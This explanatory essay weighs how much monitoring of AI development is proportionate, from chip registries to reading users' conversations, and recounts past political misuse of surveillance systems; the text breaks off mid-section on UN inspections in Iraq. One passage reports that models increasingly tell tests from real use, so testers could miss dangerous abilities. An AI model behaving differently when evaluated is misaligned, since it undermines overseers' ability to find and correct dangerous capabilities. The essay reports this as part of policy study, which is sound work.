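# Proportionate monitoring of AI development and safeguards against its political misuse

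## What is monitored in AI, by whom, and why it is disputed

Monitoring of AI is the regular collection of information about AI development or use in order to detect danger or rule-breaking. Examples include a research group estimating a company's stock of chips from its power consumption, a company scanning customers' chats for requests about weapons, and a government seeking notice of large training runs before they start. Some people want more monitoring because they expect AI to become capable of severe harm and fear that nobody outside the companies would notice in time. Others want less because they fear what a government or a company could do to its critics with the information. Many writers have both fears, so the dispute is often about what to monitor and how much monitoring is enough.

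### How companies build and run a frontier model

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first gather and clean a large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes this data, and an algorithm corrects its mistakes by adjusting the strengths of the connections in its network. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they make up the trained model, so having them means having the model. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer. It needs less computing than pre-training but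 a lot of human labour. Developers then build the model into a product with a chat window, filters and web access, and release it.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. This choice matters for monitoring because the developer can see what happens on its own servers, but not what happens with copies that others run elsewhere. Developers also keep some models for in-house use only.

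Training produces a model, and inference runs it to answer requests. Both need compute, meaning computing power and the chips that supply it. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but a popular model gives a great many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that inference already took up most AI compute. In 2025, inference used roughly half of OpenAI's compute, and research and training used the rest, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's hardware.

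A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. An H100-equivalent is a unit for measuring a stock of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines it by comparing a chip's rated speed for 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299 trillion, therefore counts as about two thirds of an H100.

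A 2023 US executive order required companies to notify the government of training runs that used more than 10^26 FLOP. At its theoretical peak speed, a single H100 would need about 1,600 years to do that much computation, and 100,000 of them would need about six days, though real runs are slower. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about seventeen times as many as two years before. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in the study, had about 600,000.

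### Five things to watch, from chips to conversations

AI monitoring can cover chips, training runs, a company's internal conduct, researchers or users' conversations, listed here from least to most personal.

Monitoring chips reveals the least about any individual. It shows where the chips are, how many there are, who owns them and how much electricity they draw, but not what they are computing. Chips are also the easiest to find. Sastry and colleagues point out that large AI data centres are detectable, that chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold and inspectors can count, and that a handful of firms control key steps in making them. Data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are easy to copy. The chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would together draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City.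 Governments can track chips through export controls or, in some proposals, an international registry, and a rival state can also use its intelligence services.

The public can also estimate how much computing power AI companies have. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divided that power across the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling and estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gave 1.64 million. Estimates are rougher where companies disclose less. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on a leaked OpenAI memo about the company, and the interval runs from 0.84 to 1.72 million.

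One weakness of counting chips is that the companies that own them are often not the ones that use them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, by Epoch AI's count, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. A register of owners would therefore list Microsoft or Amazon instead of the developer. It would also cover much unrelated business, because most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* argues.

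Observers can learn more from a training run, including who is training a model, how large it is and, with deeper access, what data and code are used. The developer knows all of this, and the cloud company that rents out the chips can infer part of it from power draw and network traffic. Governments long knew almost none of it. Sastry and colleagues write that before the 2023 order, the US government typically learned of advanced new models only after their public announcement.

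A state would need far more than an announcement to check a rival's compliance with a treaty. Many of the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) require substantial access to data centres. The paper therefore recommends building AI data centres separately from ordinary ones and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less unrelated activity. For companies, the main risk of such access is exposing trade secrets. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, so monitoring only the large final training runs would miss much of the work.

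A company's internal conduct includes its safety tests and their results, how well it protects its model weights, which models it runs in-house, and how it responds when an employee raises an alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders see little of this, least of all the in-house models. The company's own safety staff monitor it most closely. An outside auditor can check their work, a few legal regimes have begun to make such practices mandatory, and an employee can go to a regulator or the press. Monitoring at this level begins to involve individuals, because it can cover the test reports, emails and complaints they write.

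Monitoring researchers reveals where they work, what they work on, whom they meet and where they travel. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask how to make sure that experts are not working on dangerous AI. They offer "privacy preserving monitoring" as one possibility but do not say what it would look like. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists six layers of checks on whether a state keeps to an agreement, three of which concern people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These may be the quickest to put in place, since whistleblowing needs no new technology.

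China already controls the movements of its leading AI researchers. Senior staff at firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, founders of promising start-ups, and now their spouses and children need Beijing's permission even for short private trips abroad, according to Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), a Slovenian report. The restrictions are meant to stop knowledge from leaking. New border rules of September 2026 go beyond AI and allow the authorities to keep citizens in the country. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) describes the rules as covering illegal activities that threaten national or industrial security. BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) reports that officials need only deem someone a potential threat to national technology security,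 which could include a researcher who has broken no law.

Users' conversations are the most personal material monitored, since they may concern an illness, a divorce or a protest. The developer has the easiest access and may run filters that detect and block harmful requests. A government can demand records from the developer, and an auditor might see a sample. A rival state or the public should see nothing unless data leaks. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, so even a very low false-alarm rate would affect many of them. This monitoring misses people who run open-weight models on private machines.

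### Two dangers

The first argument for monitoring is that outsiders can tell little about what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Everyone else depended on those developers to run the tests and act on the results. Models also now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. If an open-weight model turns out to have such an ability after release, nobody can recall the copies.

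Barnett and Scher go much further. They expect AI to far surpass human experts, possibly in the 2020s, and think this would by default lead to human disempowerment and probably extinction. On this view, few monitoring failures would be worse than missing a secret training run.

The opposite danger is that a state or company uses monitoring to entrench itself, as has happened with monitoring systems in other fields. Sastry and colleagues see real promise in governing AI through compute, but call it a "double-edged sword" that could also "entrench authoritarian regimes". They describe several risks. Records of who computes what can expose private activity and trade secrets to officials and to anyone who steals the records. A mechanism that lets a regulator switch off chips remotely can be abused by the regulator or by a hacker. An authority that allocates compute controls a resource on which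 much of the economy depends, so large companies have a reason to capture it, and a government that runs it gains power over people it dislikes.

Monitoring can also be misused without any government involvement. A cloud provider that inspects its customers' work could steal their designs, and customers already ask for assurances that this won't happen.

How sharply the two dangers conflict depends on what is monitored. A list of data centres is of little use against dissidents, though it may help a government harass a company. An archive of conversations or of researchers' travel is more useful against dissidents.

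Barnett and Scher use their own judgement to rate the risks of four possible futures for AI. One of these risks is "bad lock-in", meaning harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship. They favour a worldwide stop to frontier AI, enforced by monitoring, and rate it low for loss of control, misuse and war. But they rate it "mid" for lock-in, the same as today's light-touch approach. They give a "high" lock-in rating to a US government project to build advanced AI first.

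### The case for government monitoring in 2021

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic made an early argument for monitoring in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that deepfakes and commercial facial recognition had caught governments off guard, and that the usual response, convening experts, was too slow. They proposed that governments build their own permanent capacity to measure and monitor AI. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as doing so continually.

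Whittlestone and Clark's main example was bias in facial recognition. In 2018, Gender Shades had shown that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems the following year and also found significant disparities. These audits were occasional, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted such testing to be continuous. They also suggested counting research papers, following scores on standard tests, and tracking where large amounts of compute were in use. For language models, the potential for both benefit and harm rose with compute, so tracking it could give early warning of who was about to build a highly capable system.

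The proposal was modest by later standards. A footnote ruled out privileged access to corporate information, so governments would see what an ordinary customer could see, although some security work would draw on classified data or on confidential information that companies shared. The proposal also openly aimed, in part, to increase government power, since better information would give governments more influence over the industry as well as help them make better decisions.

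They predicted that otherwise companies would deploy harmful technology that governments had no tools to address, the information gap would widen and lead to hurried laws, and private interests would pay for measurement schemes that suited them. The prediction about the information gap has at least partly held up. Five years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found that the public and policymakers knew little about how most advanced models are made and tested.

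The method has held up less well because it relied on an industry that published freely. By 2024, Sastry and colleagues observed, frontier developers were increasingly withholding even the amount of compute used for their main models. A government can now learn much less from what an ordinary customer sees, which is one reason later proposals ask for the access that Whittlestone and Clark had ruled out.

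### MIRI's question: how little would be enough?

In May 2025, Barnett and Scher, of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argued that the world should prepare for a Halt, an internationally agreed stop to the development of more capable AI. They ask which compute someone would have to monitor once a Halt began, and say the aim is to "monitor the minimum amount of compute necessary to avoid risks".

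The research agenda does not answer this question, one of about 400 it raises, but it shows what an answer would depend on. One factor is whether the aim is to prevent only extinction or also events that kill millions. Another is which activities count as dangerous. If only pre-training does, monitoring very large clusters may be enough. If a little extra training can make an existing model dangerous, the threshold for monitoring is much lower. Gaming chips may or may not matter. The minimum hardware to monitor also expands over time, because better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute.

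For different activities and amounts of compute, they suggest four possible levels of regulation:

- do not monitor
- monitor without restricting
- monitor with some restrictions
- prohibit

They leave open what belongs at each level and ask whether weighing costs against benefits is the right way to decide. A gaming computer might belong at the first level, and a new frontier training run during a Halt might belong at the last.

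They prefer the least invasive methods because these will be easier to get through politically, given people's worries about privacy and authoritarianism. This practical reason is a rather weak safeguard, since it would lose its force wherever people stopped objecting or could no longer object.

The four levels are also less clearly ordered than they look, because prohibition does not end the need for monitoring and may increase it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates two tasks: checking that declared uses of compute are what their owners say, and checking that there are no undeclared ones, such as a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. A ban gives people a reason to hide compute, and the search for hidden compute has no clear boundary, unlike the inspection of a declared data centre with a known address and an operator who expects inspectors.

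## What makes monitoring proportionate

The proportionality test is a standard way for courts to decide whether a government may intrude on people's privacy or freedom of speech. The intrusion must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, help to achieve that aim, go no further than necessary, and do no more harm than good. Judges developed the test long before anyone proposed inspecting AI data centres, but it applies directly to the question of how much monitoring is enough.

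The proportionality test developed in German administrative law, and the European courts later adopted it, as Lord Reed, president of the UK Supreme Court, recounts in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality* (2026). British courts formally recognised it only in 2001. Campaigners have since written a version for surveillance, a set of 13 principles that more than 400 organisations have signed. *Necessary and Proportionate* (2019), a leaflet from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, summarises them. The first five principles follow the steps of the test, and the others add safeguards, such as independent judges and notice to the people under surveillance.

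### The five steps

The government first needs a published law that permits the intrusion. If it has none, judges do not consider the later steps. Reed gives the example of a man whom the United States wanted to extradite for alleged securities fraud. He won his appeal because the British government had unlawfully failed to bring into force provisions that Parliament had enacted. The law must also be precise. According to OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), a report by the UN human rights office, it should specify who may come under surveillance, for how long, and what happens to the data. Secret rules and secret court interpretations do not count as law. An unpublished understanding between a ministry and a cloud company would therefore fail at this step, even if its contents were sensible.

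Monitoring must have a legitimate aim, which governments rarely have trouble showing. Treaties list broad aims such as national security, public safety and health, and preventing an AI catastrophe would surely qualify. But this breadth is also a weakness. EFF and ARTICLE 19's *Necessary & Proportionate* (2014), a legal commentary on the 13 principles, cites a UN expert's warning that states can use a vague idea of national security to justify targeting journalists and activists.

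The measure must also be suitable, meaning it helps achieve the aim. OHCHR requires "some chance of achieving that goal". EFF and ARTICLE 19 go further and say the measure must be effective, though it need not succeed completely. Scanning chats on a company's servers might fail this step if the worry is about people who run open-weight models at home.

Monitoring must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would do. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Russian law that made messaging services store users' communications and help the authorities decrypt them. The court found that weakening encryption would affect everyone. It warned that backdoors would make "routine, general and indiscriminate surveillance" technically possible (quoted in EU Law Analysis, 2024). It also pointed to alternatives, including forensic work on seized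 devices and better-resourced policing, according to EDRi's *European Court of Human Rights confirms*.

Courts differ on how strict this step is. The same court held in 1986 that the existence of an alternative does not by itself make a measure unjustified, as Christoffersen (2013) notes in *Human Rights as Balancing Tools*. The UN texts are stricter and call for the least intrusive option available.

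In the last step, judges balance the harm to the people affected against the importance of the aim, but they count the aim only "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement", as Reed put it. So a government can't use the whole value of national security to justify a measure that improves it only a little.

An Israeli case from 2004 shows the difference this makes. Villagers near Jerusalem challenged the route of the separation barrier, and an Israeli organisation proposed another route that would have hurt them much less, according to B'Tselem's *Judgment of the High Court of Justice in Beit Sourik*. The judges accepted the army's view that its own route was safer, so the alternative was not an equal substitute. They still voided thirty of the forty disputed kilometres because, as HaMoked's *Beit Sourik Village Council et al. v. The Government of Israel* (2004) summarises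 the ruling, the damage to residents was out of proportion to the security gained.

### How the test differs from its rivals

Cost-benefit analysis adds up the gains and losses to everyone and favours the option with the best total. A proportionality test rejects even that option if it intrudes more than it needs to. Money also matters less in a proportionality test. Software can read a billion conversations cheaply, which is an advantage in a cost-benefit analysis but doesn't make the reading less intrusive. The Independent Surveillance Review, by a British panel that examined the work of the police and intelligence agencies, called for intrusion to be weighed against its advantages "not just in cost or resource terms".

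The precautionary principle is mainly about how much evidence action requires. In the version governments adopted at Rio in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle supports acting on AI before the danger is proven, but it offers little help in choosing between a register of chips and an archive of conversations, since both are precautions.

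Risk-based regulation scales duties to danger. The reporting threshold in the 2023 US order, for example, put a duty on only the largest training runs. In its pure form, this approach doesn't consider the rights of the people the duties affect. It could require developers of the most dangerous models to send a regulator both safety test results and every customer's chats, though sending the chats is far more intrusive. The EU's AI Act sorts AI uses by risk but also requires assessments of the effect on fundamental rights for some of them.

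These approaches can work together. A government might use precaution to decide that it should act, a compute threshold to decide which companies to cover, and proportionality to decide what it may demand of them.

### Choosing the least intrusive regime

For AI, the test becomes a problem of choice. Suppose each possible monitoring regime *r* leaves a remaining risk *P(r)* and causes an intrusion *I(r)*, and that society tolerates a risk of at most *T*. Then:

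> The regime to choose is the one with the smallest *I(r)* among the lawful regimes with *P(r)* ≤ *T*, and it should be adopted only if the harm it does is not out of proportion to the risk it removes.

*T* represents the aim. A regime is suitable if it lowers the risk. Finding the smallest *I(r)* is the necessity step, but it does not replace the balance step, which is the final condition.

Intrusion has no natural unit, so *I(r)* is a ranking, parts of which are easy to establish. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* finds that measures aimed at infrastructure, such as chips, tend to affect privacy and expression only indirectly, while those aimed at the use of AI are more open to political abuse. Chip measures also vary in how intrusive they are, since tracing chips could make users' devices trackable. The number of people affected matters too.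 OHCHR rejects the defence that mass surveillance is only looking for a few people, and says that it should be judged by its effect on everyone monitored.

### An invented example

Suppose a government wants to limit the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years and has three monitoring regimes to choose from. Under the first, companies disclose their safety practices. The second adds a chip registry with inspections, and the third adds reading all conversations with AI systems.

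| Regime | Remaining risk | If society tolerates 1% | If society tolerates 0.95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | 5% | Misses the target | Misses the target |
| Chip registry with inspections | 1% | Meets the target with the least intrusion | Misses the target |
| Registry, plus reading all conversations | 0.9% | Fails the necessity step | Passes the necessity step |

At a tolerance of 1%, the government can have the registry but can't read conversations, because the registry alone meets the target. This conclusion doesn't require measuring how intrusive the reading would be. The third regime includes everything in the second and adds the reading of conversations, so it must be more intrusive.

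If the tolerance is lowered to 0.95%, the result reverses. Only the third regime meets the target, and if judges apply the necessity step strictly, only the balance step can rule it out. The outcome of that step depends on what the third regime is compared with. It removes 4.1 percentage points of risk compared with disclosure alone, but the registry accounts for 4 of those points. Reading everyone's conversations removes the other 0.1, or one chance in a thousand. The judges in the barrier case assessed the added security this way, and it is the better comparison, because otherwise a government could bundle an intrusive measure with a useful one and use the combined benefit to justify both.

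Reed's wording of the necessity step gives a judge slightly more discretion. The judge asks whether a milder measure would work "without unacceptably compromising" the aim, and might decide that 1% is close enough to 0.95%. That is sensible, but it moves some of the balancing into the necessity step.

The example also depends on which regimes are on the list. If reading only the conversations that a filter flags would leave a risk of 0.94%, the government could not justify reading every conversation, even at the stricter tolerance. Officials who want a particular power have little reason to look hard for a less intrusive option, so others should be able to propose one, as the organisation in the barrier case did.

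### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

Nobody can tell a remaining risk of 1% from one of 0.9%, and estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than that. If the true risks were a tenth of the figures in the example, disclosure alone would leave a risk of 0.5%, and even the registry would be unnecessary. If they were twice as high as those figures, no regime on the list would meet the target.

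Judges assess proportionality without probabilities. They ask whether a measure plausibly helps and whether a milder one would work about as well, and a rough ranking is often enough to answer. Uncertainty also weakens the case for some proposals more than others. In the example, the registry cuts the risk by four fifths, and reading conversations cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. An effect as large as the registry's might be detectable even with poor estimates, but the added benefit of reading conversations would be very hard to demonstrate, and a government should not be allowed to count a benefit it cannot demonstrate.

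This reply works less well for the registry itself. AI catastrophes have no track record, and a government that had to prove the danger beforehand might never be able to act. It could start with measures that would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be small. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set such conditions for policy on AI systems that automate AI research. Measures should cover only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus "that is likely to be misused". They should also impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if the risk proves unlikely. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend, among other things, that AI companies publish more about how far they have automated their own research, which would intrude on few people and would also improve the estimates.

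Such criteria favour modest steps, which will seem too slow to someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and near. That disagreement is about how likely and how near catastrophe is, a factual question that no legal test will settle.

### Does a possible extinction outweigh everything?

A more serious problem with the balance step is that it seems to permit everything. If reading all conversations lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save eight million of the roughly eight billion people alive today, in expectation. Counting the future people who would otherwise never exist makes the number vastly larger. Privacy matters, but it is hard to argue that it matters more than that, and the same arithmetic works for much smaller reductions in risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance has a similar starting point.

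The stakes affect only some of the steps of the proportionality test. However great the danger, an ineffective measure is still unjustified, and a milder measure that works equally well is still preferable. But a determined advocate of monitoring can reply that nobody should tolerate a 1% chance of extinction. If the tolerated risk falls towards zero, the regime that leaves the least risk always passes the necessity step, and that regime may well be the most intrusive one.

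A better answer is that monitoring creates catastrophic risks of its own. An archive of everyone's conversations would help a government that wanted to stay in power forever, the danger Barnett and Scher call lock-in. To continue with invented figures, if the registry brings a 0.1% chance of a lasting dictatorship and reading all conversations brings 0.5%, the extra reading removes 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk and adds 0.4 percentage points of dictatorship risk. The extra reading is worth doing only if a lasting dictatorship is less than a quarter as bad as extinction. People disagree about that, but the calculation no longer automatically favours surveillance.

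Courts have considered smaller versions of the argument. In *Klass v. Germany* in 1978, the European Court of Human Rights wrote that secret surveillance could destroy democracy "on the ground of defending it", and held that states may not adopt whatever measures they like against spies and terrorists. Germany's Constitutional Court went further in a 2008 ruling on police searches of computers, which EFF and ARTICLE 19 discuss. It counted threats to "the fundamental prerequisites of human existence" among those that can justify such a search, but it required evidence of a concrete threat even in those cases.

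Neither court was considering human extinction, and a requirement of concrete evidence is hard to apply to a danger that might give little warning. The rulings show that judges can take a threat to everyone seriously without accepting every measure against it. But if we knew that reading conversations would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of everyone dying, and that nobody would abuse the archive, refusing would be difficult to defend. The case against reading them depends largely on our not knowing either of those things.

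### Who decides what counts as low risk?

The result in the example depended on whether the tolerated risk was 1% or 0.95%, and the test provides no way to choose between them. That choice is political and depends on how much people value safety compared with privacy, how much they expect to gain from AI, and whether they count future generations. The definition of the catastrophe is also a choice, and it matters because more regimes can keep extinction unlikely than can prevent every event that kills a million people.

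A government can exploit the necessity step through the way it describes its aim. If the aim is "knowing what people ask AI systems to do", only reading their conversations will achieve it, so reading them automatically counts as necessary. The Global Network Initiative likewise warns that governments could use the international "race" in AI as a pretext for measures open to politicised enforcement.

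Every method of setting limits involves a value judgement, but Reed argues that the proportionality test makes such judgements more explicit by breaking the assessment into steps. He also says that assessing legislation is a job for lawmakers first, and that the European court gives a state more leeway if its parliament considered the issues carefully. For AI, this suggests that a legislature should debate and publish a tolerated level of risk before it knows which regime that level will favour. If a security agency sets the level in private, it can choose one that justifies the powers it already wants.

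Even an explicit test leaves a lot to the judgment of the people who apply it. Reed describes European judgments on anti-terrorism laws that state much the same principles but apply them differently, depending on whether the state was suppressing dissent, as in some Russian and Turkish cases, or preventing the encouragement of terrorism, as in some French and German ones. The outcomes may well be right, but Reed says the difference in approach isn't readily apparent from the reasoning. That would make it hard to predict how judges would treat a new system for monitoring AI.

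### Limits that no risk removes

A state may not restrict certain rights, such as freedom from torture, however great the danger. Privacy and freedom of expression are qualified rights, which a state may restrict for good enough reasons. Even so, OHCHR holds that a restriction must never destroy the essence of a right, and that privacy must remain the norm and intrusion the exception. A regime that reads every conversation appears to make intrusion the norm.

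EFF and ARTICLE 19 consider mass surveillance disproportionate by definition because it is untargeted and requires no suspicion. OHCHR says only that bulk programmes "may" be arbitrary, even if they have a legitimate aim and a proper legal basis. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted bulk interception in principle, subject to the safeguards set out in its 2021 *Big Brother Watch* judgment.

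The main argument for absolute limits is that they do not depend on anyone's estimate of the danger. Under a balancing test, a government that wants more power has a reason to exaggerate the threat, and it often holds the evidence. Absolute limits remove that reason, but they can be disastrous if the threat is real. An exception for catastrophes would solve this problem but leave little of the limits in force, because in AI policy the risk of catastrophe is the whole justification for giving the government more power.

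Limits on monitoring can ban a purpose or a method, and the case for each is different. Banning the use of AI monitoring data to punish lawful criticism does not reduce safety, because punishing critics does not make AI less dangerous. There is therefore no good reason to allow exceptions. Banning a method, such as reading all conversations or building backdoors into encryption, might reduce safety somewhat, so the case for an absolute ban depends on how likely abuse is and how bad it would be. The best reason to ban some methods too is that a ban on a purpose is harder to enforce once the data exists.

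### Who has to prove what

In principle, the burden of proof is on the state. EFF's summary includes this burden in the necessity principle, and OHCHR requires a government to show that an intrusion is necessary and proportionate to the specific risk.

In practice, judges often defer to ministers on national security, where they think the government has better information and answers to voters. In 2025, for example, the UK Supreme Court allowed ministers a wide margin of judgement and upheld sanctions against Eugene Shvidler, a businessman associated with the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich. Lord Leggatt dissented, objecting that Shvidler did not live in Russia and that there was no evidence he had economic or political connections there, as Datar recounts in *Proportionality and judicial deference*. Leggatt argued that courts fail in their duty if they rubber-stamp what the government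 asserts.

Monitoring of AI would invite the same deference, since the evidence would be technical and often secret. The government might lack that evidence too, because companies know most about their own models. It is therefore tempting to put the burden of proof on the companies, as drug regulators do when they require a manufacturer to show that a medicine is safe.

A developer can fairly be required to show that its model is safe enough to release, but that does not mean its customers should have to show why the government may not read their chats. The state should still have to justify its access, and it should need a stronger justification for reading conversations than for obtaining a list of data centres.

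The state should also have to meet the burden again whenever it wants to use the data for a new purpose. As OHCHR points out, an intrusion that is proportionate for one aim may not be for another. Many countries have let agencies collect data for one purpose and then use it for others.

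## How monitoring systems have been turned to political ends

Function creep is the gradual spread of a system to purposes other than the one that justified it. Some of it is harmless, as when police use a traffic camera to find a stolen car. Political misuse is the use of monitoring data or powers to watch, punish or silence critics, opponents or disfavoured companies. Function creep can lead to political misuse, but misuse can also begin on a system's first day if the people in charge intend it.

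Misuse can take five routes:

- Officials read data about their critics, such as a protester's messages.
- Officials enforce a rule selectively, for example by inspecting a disfavoured company and leaving its rivals alone.
- Officials attach ideological conditions to a permission, such as licensing a model only if it gives approved answers on political questions.
- Officials cut opponents off from a service they depend on, such as a bank account or a cloud provider.
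- People who think someone is watching them censor themselves, even if nobody is.

### COINTELPRO

In 1956 the FBI began a secret programme called COINTELPRO, short for counterintelligence program, to disrupt the US Communist Party. Its stated purpose was to protect national security and prevent violence. The bureau later extended it to the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, Black organisations and the student left. Agents gathered information through informers and wiretaps, then used it to get people fired, break up marriages and set groups against each other. According to the Church Committee, which investigated the programme for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, FBI headquarters approved about 2,370 such actions over fifteen years.

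In 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on Martin Luther King because the FBI suspected one of King's advisers of Communist ties. Agents later bugged King's hotel rooms. In 1964 the bureau sent him a recording with an anonymous letter, which he understood as an attempt to make him kill himself. By then the bureau was using an inquiry into foreign influence to try to destroy a critic with details of his private life.

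The Church Committee also found that the FBI had investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years, although a report in the first year found that the group tended to avoid Communist activities. The tax authority kept files on more than 11,000 people and groups and opened some tax investigations on political grounds. Presidents of both parties asked the FBI for political information. Lyndon Johnson, for example, asked for checks on the staff of his 1964 opponent.

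Activists, not an official watchdog, exposed the FBI's COINTELPRO programme. In March 1971 they broke into a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed the files to newspapers, and the bureau ended the programme the next month. In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that tied domestic security investigations more closely to suspected crime. Congress set up permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, a special court to approve foreign intelligence wiretaps.

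### Searches of protesters and donors

Section 702, a US surveillance provision that Congress passed in 2008, lets the National Security Agency collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. It is meant for foreign intelligence, including work against terrorism and espionage. But the database also includes messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and FBI staff can search part of it by an American's name. The rules required each search to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

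In May 2023 the government published an opinion of the surveillance court that described more than 278,000 improper searches. FBI staff had looked up 133 people arrested during the 2020 protests after the killing of George Floyd. One analyst had run a search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, citing concern about foreign influence. Government lawyers later found that only eight of the search terms had enough foreign connection to justify a search.

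As far as anyone has shown, these searches did much less harm than COINTELPRO. The opinion did not describe a plan to punish protesters or donors, and the FBI blamed the searches on misunderstanding of the rules. Still, the people searched had no way to know about it, and the bureau could have used whatever it found.

Some of the remedies were simple changes to software and procedure. Until 2021, a search of FBI files could include Section 702 data by default. The bureau changed its software so that staff had to choose to include it, required a lawyer's approval for large batches, and later demanded a written reason for each search on an American. Searches on Americans fell from about three million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 in the next year and 57,000 in 2023, by the government's count. The fall overstates the effect of the reform, because a single investigation of foreign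 hackers accounted for well over half of the 2021 total. Congress wrote stricter approval rules into law in 2024, but a proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a tied vote.

### Charities and the rules against terrorist financing

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and, since 2001, terrorist financing. It can put a country with weak controls on a public "grey list", which makes banks and investors more wary of it. Recommendation 8, its standard on nonprofit organisations, originally described them as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. This wording gave governments an internationally approved reason to control nonprofits.

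Several governments used rules against money laundering and terrorist financing to target critics in 2020. Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the transactions of 37 organisations and 20 individuals, including investigative journalists and human rights groups. Uganda froze the accounts of two prominent civil society networks weeks before a general election, alleging terrorist financing, and unfroze them after the vote. Turkey passed a law, nominally to prevent the financing of weapons of mass destruction, that let its interior minister suspend the officers of associations facing terrorism prosecutions. The Turkish government cited criticism of Turkey's controls by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a reason for the law.

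FATF removed the words "particularly vulnerable" from Recommendation 8 in 2016 and began studying the unintended consequences of its standards in 2021. It revised the recommendation again in November 2023. Measures must now be focused, proportionate and based on risk. They must apply only to the kinds of nonprofit that are at risk and must not unduly disrupt legitimate work.

The revision addresses a flaw in the original incentives. For years, a government risked a bad evaluation for controlling charities too little but had little to fear from FATF for controlling them too much. An international agreement on AI could create the same imbalance if its inspectors looked only for lax enforcement. The new wording has limits, because FATF can criticise a government but cannot unfreeze a charity's account.

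### Wanted notices against dissidents

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, helps governments catch fugitives who cross borders by circulating Red Notices, which ask police in its 196 member countries to find someone and provisionally arrest them pending extradition. Article 3 of INTERPOL's constitution forbids any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character, but the accusations in a Red Notice come from member governments, which can describe a dissident as a terrorist or fraudster.

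China obtained an INTERPOL notice on terrorism charges against Dolkun Isa, an exiled Uyghur activist. He faced detention and questioning on his travels for years before INTERPOL deleted the notice in 2018. A government can use such a notice to have other countries' police stop a critic from travelling, and the critic often loses access to banking as well.

INTERPOL tightened its procedures between 2015 and 2017. It adopted a policy against issuing notices for refugees when the request came from the country they had fled. It also set up a team to review notices before publication and gave the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files, which hears complaints, the power to make binding decisions.

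The reforms did not protect Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer and critic of his government who had refugee status in Australia. Thai police arrested him on his honeymoon in November 2018 because of an INTERPOL notice that Bahrain had requested. INTERPOL withdrew the notice within days because it broke the refugee policy, but Thailand still held him for 76 days. Deleting a record from a shared system does little to help someone another country has already arrested because of it.

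### Spying through weapons inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and, despite years of Iraqi obstruction, helped uncover a biological weapons programme. The inspectors depended on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence.

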